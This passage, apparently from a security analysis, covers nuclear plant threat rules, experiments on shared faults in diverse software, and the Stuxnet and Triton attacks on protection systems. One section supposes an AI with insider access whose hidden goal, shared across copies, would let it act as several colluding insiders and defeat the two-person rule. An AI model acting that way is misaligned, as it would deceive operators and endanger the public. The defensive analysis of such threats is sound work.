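Real attackers may exceed the limits of the design basis threat, and the NRC takes time to revise them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered interim security measures within about five months. It issued a revised design basis threat to operators in April 2003, some 19 months after the attacks, and the corresponding general rule took effect in 2007. That pace may be acceptable when the main question is how many armed people might arrive at the gate, but it is slow for software, especially if the attacker's capabilities improve several times a year.

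The NRC could rely less on its description of the attacker by reasoning from consequences, as it does when it requires operators to plan for losing a large area of the plant to fire. Planners work out what equipment would remain and how staff would use it to cool the fuel, without having to predict the exact cause of the fire. Someone still has to set a limit on how much of the plant is assumed lost, but a mistaken forecast of the attacker's weapons matters less.

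### Changes for existing and advanced reactors

Recent American changes mostly concern how plants must meet the threat. In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to phase out NRC-led force-on-force drills by 2028, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plants will then lead the drills while the NRC observes. The NRC explained in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that the revised inspection programme would need about half its previous resources and concentrate on the most important security issues. The agency has 25 years of experience to draw on, but a plant that leads the test of its own defences has less reason to look for an attack that nobody expected.

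The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 security proposal would remove the fixed minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. It would also let operators rely on police or other off-site forces for some or all of the armed response, with prior approval if they relied on them entirely. Guards would have two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Plants would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year and defend against the design basis threat in § 73.1.

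A more fundamental change is an exemption for plants with no "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if an attacker within the design basis threat could disable it, nobody could remedy the damage in time, and its loss would irreversibly lead to a radiation dose above the regulatory reference values. Under the Part 53 rules, a licensee who shows that a plant has no such sets is exempt from most of the physical security rule. The licensee must show this without relying on guards, operators or other active measures. The June proposal would offer a similar exemption to other reactors, though cyber security rules would still apply.

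This reward makes sense for a reactor that cools itself without pumps or human help, because its designers have removed targets that guards would otherwise have to protect. But whether a target set is "achievable" still depends on the attacker's assumed limits. An analyst may rule out a target set because it would take skills or equipment beyond the design basis threat. If attackers later acquire those abilities, the plant may have few guards to stop them.

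Cyber protection is also becoming narrower for some plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once denied a petition to confine its cyber rule to equipment directly related to radiological sabotage. The optional Part 53 rule comes closer to what the petitioner wanted, since it covers attacks that could lead to doses above the reference values or disable necessary physical security functions. This directs effort to the most dangerous equipment, but it relies on analysts to recognise every way an attack on a minor computer could lead to a serious release.

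Several of these changes are unfinished. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final security rule, about seven weeks after the order's 18-month deadline. The expected date for a separate licensing rule, covering microreactors and other reactors of comparable risk, was two weeks later. That rule also affects the security regulations in Part 73, according to a Health Physics Society list (HPS, 2026).

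### Where an AI would strain the limits

An AI would still need people or machines to carry out a physical assault, because explosives and vehicles have to reach the plant. The assumed size of the attacking force may therefore remain fairly realistic. The number of attackers is a much poorer measure of the threat in a cyber attack, because one person can run many copies of a program and direct them at different systems at once.

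AI's effect on attackers' skill is less clear-cut. The design basis threat already includes attackers who know which equipment to destroy. An AI might give a small group the knowledge of reactor engineering and control software that once required several specialists. More groups could then reach the level that plants must already defend against. The existing defences should still work against these groups, but attacks would become more likely, even if the strongest attackers became no stronger.

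A fast attack could invalidate the target sets. Analysts count an operator action only when there is enough time for it and attackers cannot interfere. An AI that adapted its attack as the operators responded might leave too little time to connect the imaginary plant's portable pump. H would then no longer protect anything, and the tank would again be a target set by itself.

A patient attacker could compromise a controller one year and its backup the next, then leave both working normally until the attack. Analysts who think of the design basis threat as an assault lasting hours might treat the two compromises as unrelated incidents. The fault tree can represent the joint failure, but finding the compromises before the attack would require checks on each system.

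The assumptions behind the design basis threat would probably fit an AI with inside access worst. If an operator let an AI edit control software or write maintenance instructions, the AI would have access otherwise given to vetted employees, but drug tests and psychological assessments would reveal nothing about it. The two-person rule would not help much if the second "person" were another copy of the same model, since a fault or hidden goal in one would probably be in both. If the same model also worked for the plant's supplier and its security department, it could act like several cooperating insiders, and the public rules do not specify how many of those a plant must be able to stop.

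Security analysts could examine this with their existing method by giving the model its own symbol in the fault tree, as with K, and entering it wherever the model can alter equipment or what the operators see. If the model is then the only member of a target set, the operator should reduce the model's access before relying on any backup.

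## Experiments on diverse software, against bugs and against attackers

An attacker can more easily disable both a trip system and its backup if the two share weaknesses. Researchers can measure how often different versions of a program share weaknesses by running them all on the same inputs. The best-known experiment of this kind studied only accidental bugs, but its data also give some idea of what an attacker could do by choosing the input.

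### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s engineers had proposed paired programs for reactor shutdown systems. The case for such designs assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

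Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each write a program for a simplified missile defence system. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

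They ran the accepted programs on one million random cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a well-tested reference program. Each case stood for an unusual radar event, so the million cases represented about 20 years of use.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same case would have been:

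P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs failed independently, the expected number of cases in the million tests where more than one failed would be about 127, given their measured failure rates, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repeat. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

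About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities.

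Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a group of three with majority voting failed on about 40, making it some 18 times more reliable. Based on the individual failure rates, the group would have failed on only about 1 case in a million if the programs had failed independently, so assuming independence overstated its reliability by a factor of about 40.

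### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment as casual classroom work with too little testing. They thought its six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas the specification in an experiment of their own was 64 pages long. They also conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their experiment, six teams' programs had contained 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair.

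In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed for such a test. Its longer specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, so its programmers had less freedom to differ.

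The most persuasive evidence in the reply is a NASA-led replication in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The project used methods close to UCLA's to collect 20 programs from four universities, and ran them on 921,000 cases. These programs did not fail independently either. The objection about students is harder to dismiss, but it applies to UCLA's experiments too, and nobody had shown that professionals would share fewer mistakes.

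Some of the disagreement was about emphasis. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues) notes that a later analysis of the 1986 data found a substantial gain in reliability from using several versions. Knight and Leveson had never denied this, but objected to claims of extremely high reliability that depended on multiplying failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) went further and argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

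Aircraft designers use diverse software without relying on it alone. Powell and colleagues describe how each flight control computer in the Airbus A320 runs two different programs and disconnects its output if their results differ. Another computer then takes over, and if all the computers fail, the pilots have a limited manual backup.

### Versions written by AI

The cost of writing each program several times used to limit N-version programming, but AI has largely removed that obstacle. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models, asked each for a program in three languages, and accepted the 48 of 69 attempts that passed 200 tests.

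Of these 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A single poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected number and makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. The overlap is clearer when the programs are compared in pairs. Of the 210 pairs formed by the 21 programs that failed, 121 consisted of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these matching pairs were written in different languages or by different companies' agents.

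Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mainly by outvoting the worst programs. Voting could not help where two members of a group had made the geometry mistake.

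A broader test gave a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. An operator who has one model write both the primary and the backup software should therefore expect different prompts to add little protection.

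The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This matters for security because an attacker would probably try such inputs early.

Neither experiment used the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is less clear that they would share fewer of them. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less in common with other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

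### The average and the worst case

Programmers who work independently can still fail on the same parts of a problem, because some parts are hard for nearly everyone. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) took a formula for this effect from software reliability research and applied it to security. Its example was a pair of intrusion detectors, but the formula also fits two channels of a protection system.

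Call each situation in which the channels should act a demand, x, and let P(x) be the probability that the next demand is x. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that channel A fails on that demand, and θ_B(x) the same for channel B. Channel A's overall failure probability, Q_A, is the average of θ_A over all demands, and Q_B is the average of θ_B. If the channels fail independently once the demand is fixed, then:

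P(both fail) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail is Q_A Q_B. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, and both then fail together less often than independent channels would.

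Suppose that 1 demand in 1,000 is hard, and that each channel has a 50% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Q_A and Q_B are then both 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on 2.5 demands in 10 million. But both can fail only on a hard demand, where the probability that they do is 0.5 × 0.5. The true figure is therefore 0.001 × 0.25, or 2.5 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times higher, and nearly all of it is covariance. The beta factor is 0.5, since half of each channel's failures coincide with a failure of the other.

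This is still an average over the demands that arise by accident. An attacker who can choose the demand will choose a bad one, so the average becomes a maximum:

P(attack succeeds) = max θ_A(x) θ_B(x), over the demands the attacker can cause

In the example this is 0.25, so an attacker who can cause a hard demand defeats both channels 1 time in 4. P(x) has disappeared from the formula. As a result, some changes that make accidents much less likely do nothing against the attacker:

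| Channels' weaknesses | One channel fails by accident | Both fail by accident | Both fail when an attacker picks the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak on the same hard demands | 5 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 |
| The same, but hard demands are 100 times rarer | 5 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 |
| A always fails on one half of the hard demands, B always on the other half | 5 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

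Making the hard demands rarer improves the accident figures a hundredfold but does not change the attacker's chance of success. In the last row, each channel is as unreliable as in the first, but no single demand makes both fail. To stop this attacker, the defender has to eliminate the overlap between the channels' failures or prevent the attacker from producing the hard demands, for instance by blocking access to the sensor signals.

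The figure of 1 in 4 may also be too low. Software usually fails every time on the same input, so an attacker with copies of both programs could search for an input that defeats both and then use it with near certainty. The search might be short. Two of the programs from 1986 failed on 2,297 and 936 of the million cases. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same cases, but they did so on 325. Someone testing random inputs on copies of these two programs would need about 3,000 tries, on average, to find one that defeated both.

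### Does probability still apply?

Littlewood and Strigini defend describing attacks with probabilities, even though attackers choose their inputs on purpose. They point out that twenty years earlier, people had objected to using probabilities for software because a bug produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. But nobody knows when those conditions will next arise, and a system's owner likewise does not know who will attack, when, or with what knowledge. The attacker is also uncertain about the system. For one-off events, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes that something will happen, so it does not require a long record of past attacks.

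Littlewood and Strigini do not expect accurate forecasts. Data on vandalism by many people may allow some extrapolation, but they consider it "close to impossible" for a single attack by a hostile government. They value probability mainly for comparing designs and making experts state their assumptions. They also recommend measuring an intrusion detector separately against each type of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks.

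This argument seems right about uncertainty, but it does not justify using the accident average for attacks, because attackers choose demands in response to the defences. Game models try to represent that response. A defender without such a model can still use the formula by calculating the result for each type of attack and looking at the worst, instead of averaging the results with guessed weights.

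### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making channels less likely to fail together:

- Separation here includes separate power supplies and programming teams as well as physical distance. The best result one could naturally expect is independence.
- Forced diversity makes the channels respond differently to causes that reach them both. A manager might require two teams to use different algorithms, without knowing exactly which mistakes this will prevent.
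- Tailored diversity uses knowledge of particular threats. The designer makes each channel strong where the other is weak, so that the covariance becomes negative.

The value of redundancy depends on the threat. The internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses, were designed so that the system would keep working if any one of them survived. They were in different places, so a fire at one would hardly affect the others, and physically attacking all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. Distance gave much less protection against an attacker who flooded them with traffic from hijacked computers all over the internet. If all the servers had run the same software, an attacker could have used one hidden flaw to break into all of them. And if corrupting one server were enough to subvert the whole set, each extra server would have given the attacker another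 way in.

Most diversity in nuclear protection systems, such as pairing analogue and digital channels, is probably separation or forced diversity. To tailor the channels against an attacker, designers would need a list of the attacks each channel is vulnerable to.

### Flaws shared by operating systems

A cheap way to get diversity is to buy products from different suppliers. Miguel Garcia of the University of Lisbon (not the Garcia at the NRC), Bessani and colleagues examined how well this works for operating systems in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013). They took 2,270 security flaws in 11 systems from a US government database covering 1994 to 2011, and counted how many affected both systems in each possible pair. They counted separately for a fully equipped server, a server without applications, and a server without applications that an attacker could reach only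 over the network.

| Pair of systems | Shared flaws, full server | Without applications | Without applications, network attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 120 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Debian and Windows 2000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

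Products from the same family shared many flaws because they reused code, while unrelated systems shared few. Eleven of the 55 pairs had no shared flaws on a full server, and 21 had none on the most restricted server. Removing applications and local access eliminated much of the overlap without making the systems any more different, and cut the number of flaws shared by Debian and Red Hat by about 80%.

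On the restricted servers, 130 flaws affected two operating systems, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more. One of those seven was in how six systems handled network connections, and could have let an attacker put them out of service. Another affected five systems because they could all run the same name-server software. Garcia and colleagues also cite a less encouraging count by Rajnovic, who found that 21% of 2,356 flaws published by US-CERT, an American government security team, affected more than one vendor. That count covered applications and other products as well as operating systems.

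These numbers are not the probability of a successful attack. They may overstate the danger, since a flaw common to two systems may need a different attack program for each. But they may also understate it, because the database contains only reported flaws, and an attacker needs just one that is still secret. An attacker can also use different flaws against different systems. Garcia and colleagues consider a group of four servers that can tolerate one compromised member. If all four are identical, one secret flaw is enough to defeat the group. If they are fully diverse, the attacker must find at least two and use them before anyone repairs the first. This makes an attack harder, but a patient attacker with enough resources may still succeed.

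### Variants with no common weakness

For some attacks, designers can deliberately build in differences instead of hoping that two products have different flaws. *N-Variant Systems* (2006), by Cox, Evans and colleagues, including John Knight of the 1986 experiment, describes one method. A tool automatically turns one program into two or more variants that behave identically on normal inputs. Another component copies every input to all the variants, and a monitor stops the system if their behaviour diverges.

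In one version of the method, every valid memory address begins with the binary digit 0 in the first variant and with 1 in the second. Many attacks make a program use a specific address that the attacker supplies. Any such address will be invalid in one of the variants. That variant crashes, and the monitor stops the other before it can send anything out.

Another version puts a different tag on each variant's instructions, so code that an attacker inserts cannot carry the correct tag for both. Both versions work even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ, because the protection doesn't depend on a secret. This is an advantage over methods that rearrange each computer's memory at random, which fail if someone discovers the arrangement.

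The guarantee requires two conditions. The variants must remain in equivalent states during normal operation, and any input in the chosen class of attacks that compromises one variant must make another raise an alarm. If both hold, and success means compromising the system without detection, the maximum in the attacker's formula is zero for that class. Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, later extended the method, which they described as tailored diversity, to some attacks that corrupt data.

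Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. Cox and colleagues first ran the variants on separate machines, but small differences between the machines could cause false alarms or let an attacker push the variants into different states. They then moved both variants onto one computer and compared them at each request to the operating system. That made the comparison more reliable, but the variants now shared an operating system.

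Several kinds of attack remain outside the guarantee:

- An attack that specifies a location relative to another one, or changes only part of an address, may work on both variants.
- A mistake in what the original program is meant to do will appear in every variant.
- An attacker who controls the monitor, the component that copies the inputs, or the shared operating system may be able to bypass the comparison.
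- An attacker can still cause a shutdown. Cox and colleagues count this as a success, because the attacker can no longer steal or alter data.

False sensor readings would be another gap for a protection system. If an attacker replaces a dangerous pressure reading with a normal one before the system copies it for both variants, both receive the same false value. Neither variant signals a trip, so the monitor detects no difference between them.

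## Stuxnet at Natanz: protection system and operator displays attacked together

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was malicious software that attackers used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Falsified sensor readings were central to it. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, the New York Times reporter David Sanger (2012) traced it to a secret American operation called Olympic Games. Langner (2013), a German consultant on the security of industrial control systems, showed in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Stuxnet contained two quite different attacks. The earlier attack is more relevant here because it used the plant's own protection system to cause damage while the operators' screens showed normal conditions.

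### The cascade and its protection system

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast rotor, which slightly separates the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. Engineers therefore connect many centrifuges in stages to form a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, and enriched gas left at one end and depleted gas at the other.

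Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, came from a stolen European design and broke down often. Iran could build replacements faster than the machines failed, but the failures endangered their neighbours. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), a crashing centrifuge releases a pulse of hot gas that can destroy others down the line. Iran therefore added a protection system with two levels:

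- Isolation valves sit on the three thin pipes of each centrifuge. If a sensor detects dangerous vibration, the system closes them within milliseconds and the rest of the cascade keeps running.
- Exhaust valves deal with a side effect of isolation. When several centrifuges in one stage are cut off, the gas pressure in the others rises. Each stage has a small pressure controller that opens an exhaust valve above a set limit and releases gas into a dump system.

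The main controllers, made by Siemens, operated the isolation valves and collected the pressure readings. One controller served up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The control-room screens showed the values that these controllers held.

### The first attack

Someone submitted a copy of the early version to a malware scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it as malicious for years. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, analysed it for the security company Symantec. The code placed itself between the main controller's legitimate program and the electrical signals from the plant. It waited for weeks of steady operation, and then:

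1. It recorded the sensor readings 21 times, one second apart.
2. It replayed the recording in a loop to the legitimate program, and through it to the screens and any software alarms.
3. It closed the isolation valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked, including all those at the two ends. Gas kept flowing in but could no longer leave normally.
4. It stopped when the pressure near the feed stage reached about five times its normal value, or after about two hours.

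If operators tried to adjust the valves during the attack, the malicious code blocked them. The legitimate program kept running throughout and had not failed, but its readings were false and its commands no longer reached the valves.

The Institute estimated that the gas pressure at the rotor wall was normally 20 to 30 torr and that the gas would turn solid at about 130 torr. A fivefold rise would bring the pressure to between 100 and 150 torr. Solid deposits could then unbalance the rotor and wreck the centrifuge.

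The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure before that. Their pressure controllers were the most independent part of the system, since each could open its valve without a command from the main controller. But they had a data link to it. Langner thinks the attackers used this link to change the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the pressure controllers would register any pressure as normal. In *Stuxnet und die Folgen*, Langner (2017) suggests they may have chosen this method because, if they had held the valves shut with direct commands, a technician would have seen the real pressure on each pressure controller's own display.

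### What the code shows and what Langner infers

Some parts of this account are more certain than others.

| Part of the first attack | Basis |
|---|---|
| Recording readings and replaying them | The code |
| Closing isolation valves in six of 18 cascades | The code, which looks for device labels that fit the layout of Natanz |
| Keeping the exhaust valves shut | Langner's identification of the valves, partly from footage of control-room screens |
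| Changing the calibration of the pressure sensors | Langner's assumption, which he makes "with some uncertainty left" |
| Avoiding catastrophic damage on purpose | Langner's inference from how closely the code monitored the plant |

McDonald and colleagues thought the valves in the third row controlled the flow into or out of each stage. Langner disagreed, because the screens showed gas passing through them in only one direction, into a separate collecting pipe. The Institute also thought most of these valves might lead to the dump system. Near the end of the attack, the code opened nearly all of them, which would have emptied the cascade.

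The damage is uncertain. The Institute calculated that the first attack could have destroyed all 54 centrifuges whose valves stayed open (a third of the cascade), or up to 30 (about 18%) if those in the feed stage survived. Up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's early operation, close to the lower figure, but the Institute noted that incompetent operation could also explain this and called its conclusion preliminary. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers were infected. He later judged that the first attack probably had some effect, since inspectors found extra gas in the dump system.

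Estimates of the whole campaign's effect also differ. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said the official internal estimate was a delay of 18 months to two years, but that some outside experts thought Iran had recovered fairly quickly. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence of how such an attack can work, but much weaker evidence of how often one would succeed.

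### The later attack left the protection system working

In 2009 the attackers turned to the system that controlled rotor speed, which used smaller controllers. About once a month, the new code changed the speed. In one run it raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. In the next it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes in all. Rotors vibrate at certain speeds and can break whenever they pass through them.

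The later code suspended the legitimate program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read them would have shown the last normal value, which looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation. Popular accounts often describe this attack as a replay of recorded readings, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

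The attackers also did not try to disable the protection system in the later attack. If rotors cracked, the isolation valves closed and the exhaust valves relieved the pressure, as designed. This limited the damage from each crash but apparently did not stop the controllers from driving the rotors too fast. A protection system that works as designed may not protect against a cause of failure that its designers relied on the control system to prevent.

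### One point of entry

The first attack resembles the imaginary plant in which one controller, K, both starts the pumps and shows the operators whether water is flowing. At Natanz, the main controllers operated the isolation valves, could adjust the devices that operated the exhaust valves, and supplied the readings for alarms and screens. The attackers could therefore prevent the protective action and hide the need for it by altering these controllers.

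In his 2017 book, Langner argues that the press overstated the importance of the false screens. He considers the false readings inside the controllers more important, because they defeated the automatic protection before any operator could have been involved. He seems right about the sequence, but the screens still mattered, because operators who saw true readings might have cut off the feed by other means during an attack lasting up to two hours.

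Redundancy would have made little difference. Langner thinks Iran probably used a redundant version of the main controller, since the code contains routines for it. A second processor takes over when the first breaks down, but here both would have kept working and run the altered program.

Langner also argues that diversity makes accidental failures exponentially less likely but increases the attacker's work only linearly. If n channels fail independently, each with probability q, and an attacker needs effort c₁ to defeat the first, c₂ for the second and so on, then:

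P(all fail by accident) = qⁿ

attacker's effort = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

When q is 1 in 1,000, adding a second channel makes accidental failure of the whole system 1,000 times less likely, but it only doubles the work for an attacker who finds both channels equally hard to compromise. The pressure sensors at Natanz did not require even that extra work, because those at the cascade's inlet and outlets used the same products and logic as those on the stages, and one method would have worked on all of them.

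Diversity helps most against an attacker when the second channel requires a different kind of access, so the argument is too pessimistic if it treats every channel as one more product to break into. Defeating a channel with no software and no data link may require a person at the equipment with a tool, which is a different kind of operation from altering a second controller. The attacker must also make all the methods work at the same time and keep each one hidden until then.

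### Why agreement between sensors was no help

Engineers often find a faulty sensor by comparing it with another that measures the same thing. Let x be the true pressure, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two sensors. The comparison gives:

difference = (x + e₁) − (x + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

If one sensor drifts by 10 units while the other stays accurate, their readings differ by 10, which can trigger an alarm. An attacker who adds the same error to both sensors avoids this alarm because the readings still match, however large the error. Adding more sensors does not help if the attacker can falsify them all.

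A more sophisticated check tests whether different quantities are consistent, such as the pressure in a stage and the flow of gas into it. Someone who invented the readings might get such relationships wrong, but a recording preserves them because the real plant produced all the values together, including the usual small fluctuations.

The recording could have been detected because real fluctuations do not repeat every 21 seconds. A program could have looked for the repetition, or an operator could have changed a setting slightly and checked whether the readings responded. But the attackers could have defeated a program running on the infected controllers, and with more effort they could have simulated irregular readings and plausible responses.

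Like Stuxnet, the sabotage software fast16 was an attempt to make false results agree. It dates from 2005 and altered the results of high-precision calculations. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it in 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) quoted their conclusion that its makers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". An engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a colleague's computer could then have got the same wrong answer.

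### What could have revealed the attacks

Simple mechanical pressure gauges on a few stages would probably have exposed the first attack to anyone who looked at them. If Langner is right about the calibration, the attackers considered local displays important enough to build a special method for falsifying them. Those displays were separate from the control room but not from the main controller. An indication is independent only if its sensor, calibration and display are all beyond the attacker's control.

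A hardwired alarm would also not have depended on someone walking past. A pressure switch wired directly to a bell could have set it off well before the pressure reached five times normal. It would have been much less useful against the later attack, which changed the centrifuges' speed and did not at first affect pressure. Detecting that attack would have required a separate speed meter, or possibly just someone close enough to hear the change.

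If the hum of the centrifuges followed their speed, its pitch would have risen by about a musical fourth when the rotors went from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute, and in the other run the hum would have almost died away. In *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers*, Hagerott (2014), a former chief nuclear engineer in the US Navy, thinks the staff should have noticed. He regards human factors as the main source of failure at Natanz and as the best hope for early detection. He wants operators to know their machines well and to pay particular attention to physical signs that do not come through the electronics.

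This is good advice, but the criticism is a little harsh. Langner notes that staff in the cascade hall may have been wearing protective headsets. The first attack was not meant to change the rotor speed, so there may have been little to hear. Staff were also used to broken centrifuges, and isolated machines appeared on their screens even during an official press visit. The attackers exploited this by causing damage that looked like the usual failures. According to *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (Sanger, 2012), the Iranians knew their centrifuges were failing but did not realise for the first couple of years that anyone was attacking them. They fired people, which probably discouraged others from reporting odd sounds.

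Engineers also could not rely on the usual software to inspect the controllers. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* describes how the later version of Stuxnet hid its changes to the controllers' programs. Engineers would have needed an uninfected computer to find those changes.

Uranium accounting was another independent but slow way to notice a problem. The plant should have used about ten units of feed for each unit of enriched product. The Institute found from international inspectors' reports that the plant used more than this during most of 2007 and again from late 2008, perhaps because gas was going into the dump system. Someone who accounts for uranium separately can notice that some is missing even when pressure readings are false. But ordinary breakdowns could produce the same discrepancy, and quarterly figures come too late to stop a two-hour attack.

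### How far this applies to a power reactor

A power reactor separates protection from control much more strictly than Natanz did. It has several trip channels, as well as independent displays and manual controls, which are hardwired in some designs. An attacker who altered one controller in such a plant should not be able to block a trip and falsify every display.

The protective action also differs between Natanz and a reactor. Closing one isolation valve protects a cascade, but closing hundreds can destroy it, so the attackers could use the protective equipment itself to cause damage. Inserting all of a reactor's control rods is the safe response, so an attacker who misused the trip system this way would mostly cause spurious trips.

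The shared routes into the equipment are more of a concern. Natanz had no internet connection, and Langner thinks the first version arrived on a contractor's engineering workstation or a USB stick. A reactor's channels may operate separately but still get their settings from the same workstation, which someone could use to falsify the calibration of one channel after another. The later Triton attack showed that dedicated safety controllers are also vulnerable. An AI whose job already included adjusting the controllers and preparing the displays would not need to break in.

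Independent indications would also make a hidden attack more expensive. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into concealment, and every gauge that the attackers could not alter would have made concealment harder. This deters an attacker who wants to remain undetected for years, but does little against one who needs to deceive the operators for only ten minutes or does not mind being caught.

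In his 2017 book, Langner goes further, claiming that an attacker could cause a reactor meltdown without touching the safety system at all. The attacker would make less important equipment fail in a combination so unlikely that the designers had never considered it. No one has demonstrated this scenario. A trip system responds to measured conditions whatever their cause, so an unusual combination of failures would not be enough by itself. The attacker would have to produce a condition that the sensors missed or that developed too fast for the safety equipment, and whether that is possible depends on the plant.

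## Triton: an attack on safety controllers, and the misuse of fail-safe design

In 2017 intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Unlike the controllers at Natanz, which both ran the process and protected it, these only provided protection, but the intruders still reached them. A mistake in the intruders' code then made the controllers shut down the plant twice. Fail-safe design thus exposed the attack, but an adversary could also misuse that design by provoking shutdowns until staff stopped trusting the equipment that caused them.

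### The refinery and its safety controllers

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the case from public reports. Petro Rabigh is a large refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. Its Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers protected equipment such as burners and sulphur recovery units, where a failure could cause an explosion or release toxic hydrogen sulphide. If a safety controller detects a dangerous condition, it stops the process, and the ordinary control system cannot override the shutdown.

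Each controller had three processors. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that all three run the same logic and vote on every output, and that the controller removes a processor from service if it disagrees with the other two. This protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against someone who changes the program in the same way on all three.

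A US indictment accuses a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute and unnamed others of carrying out the attack. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations.

Accounts of how long the intruders had access vary widely:

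- The indictment covers May to September 2017.
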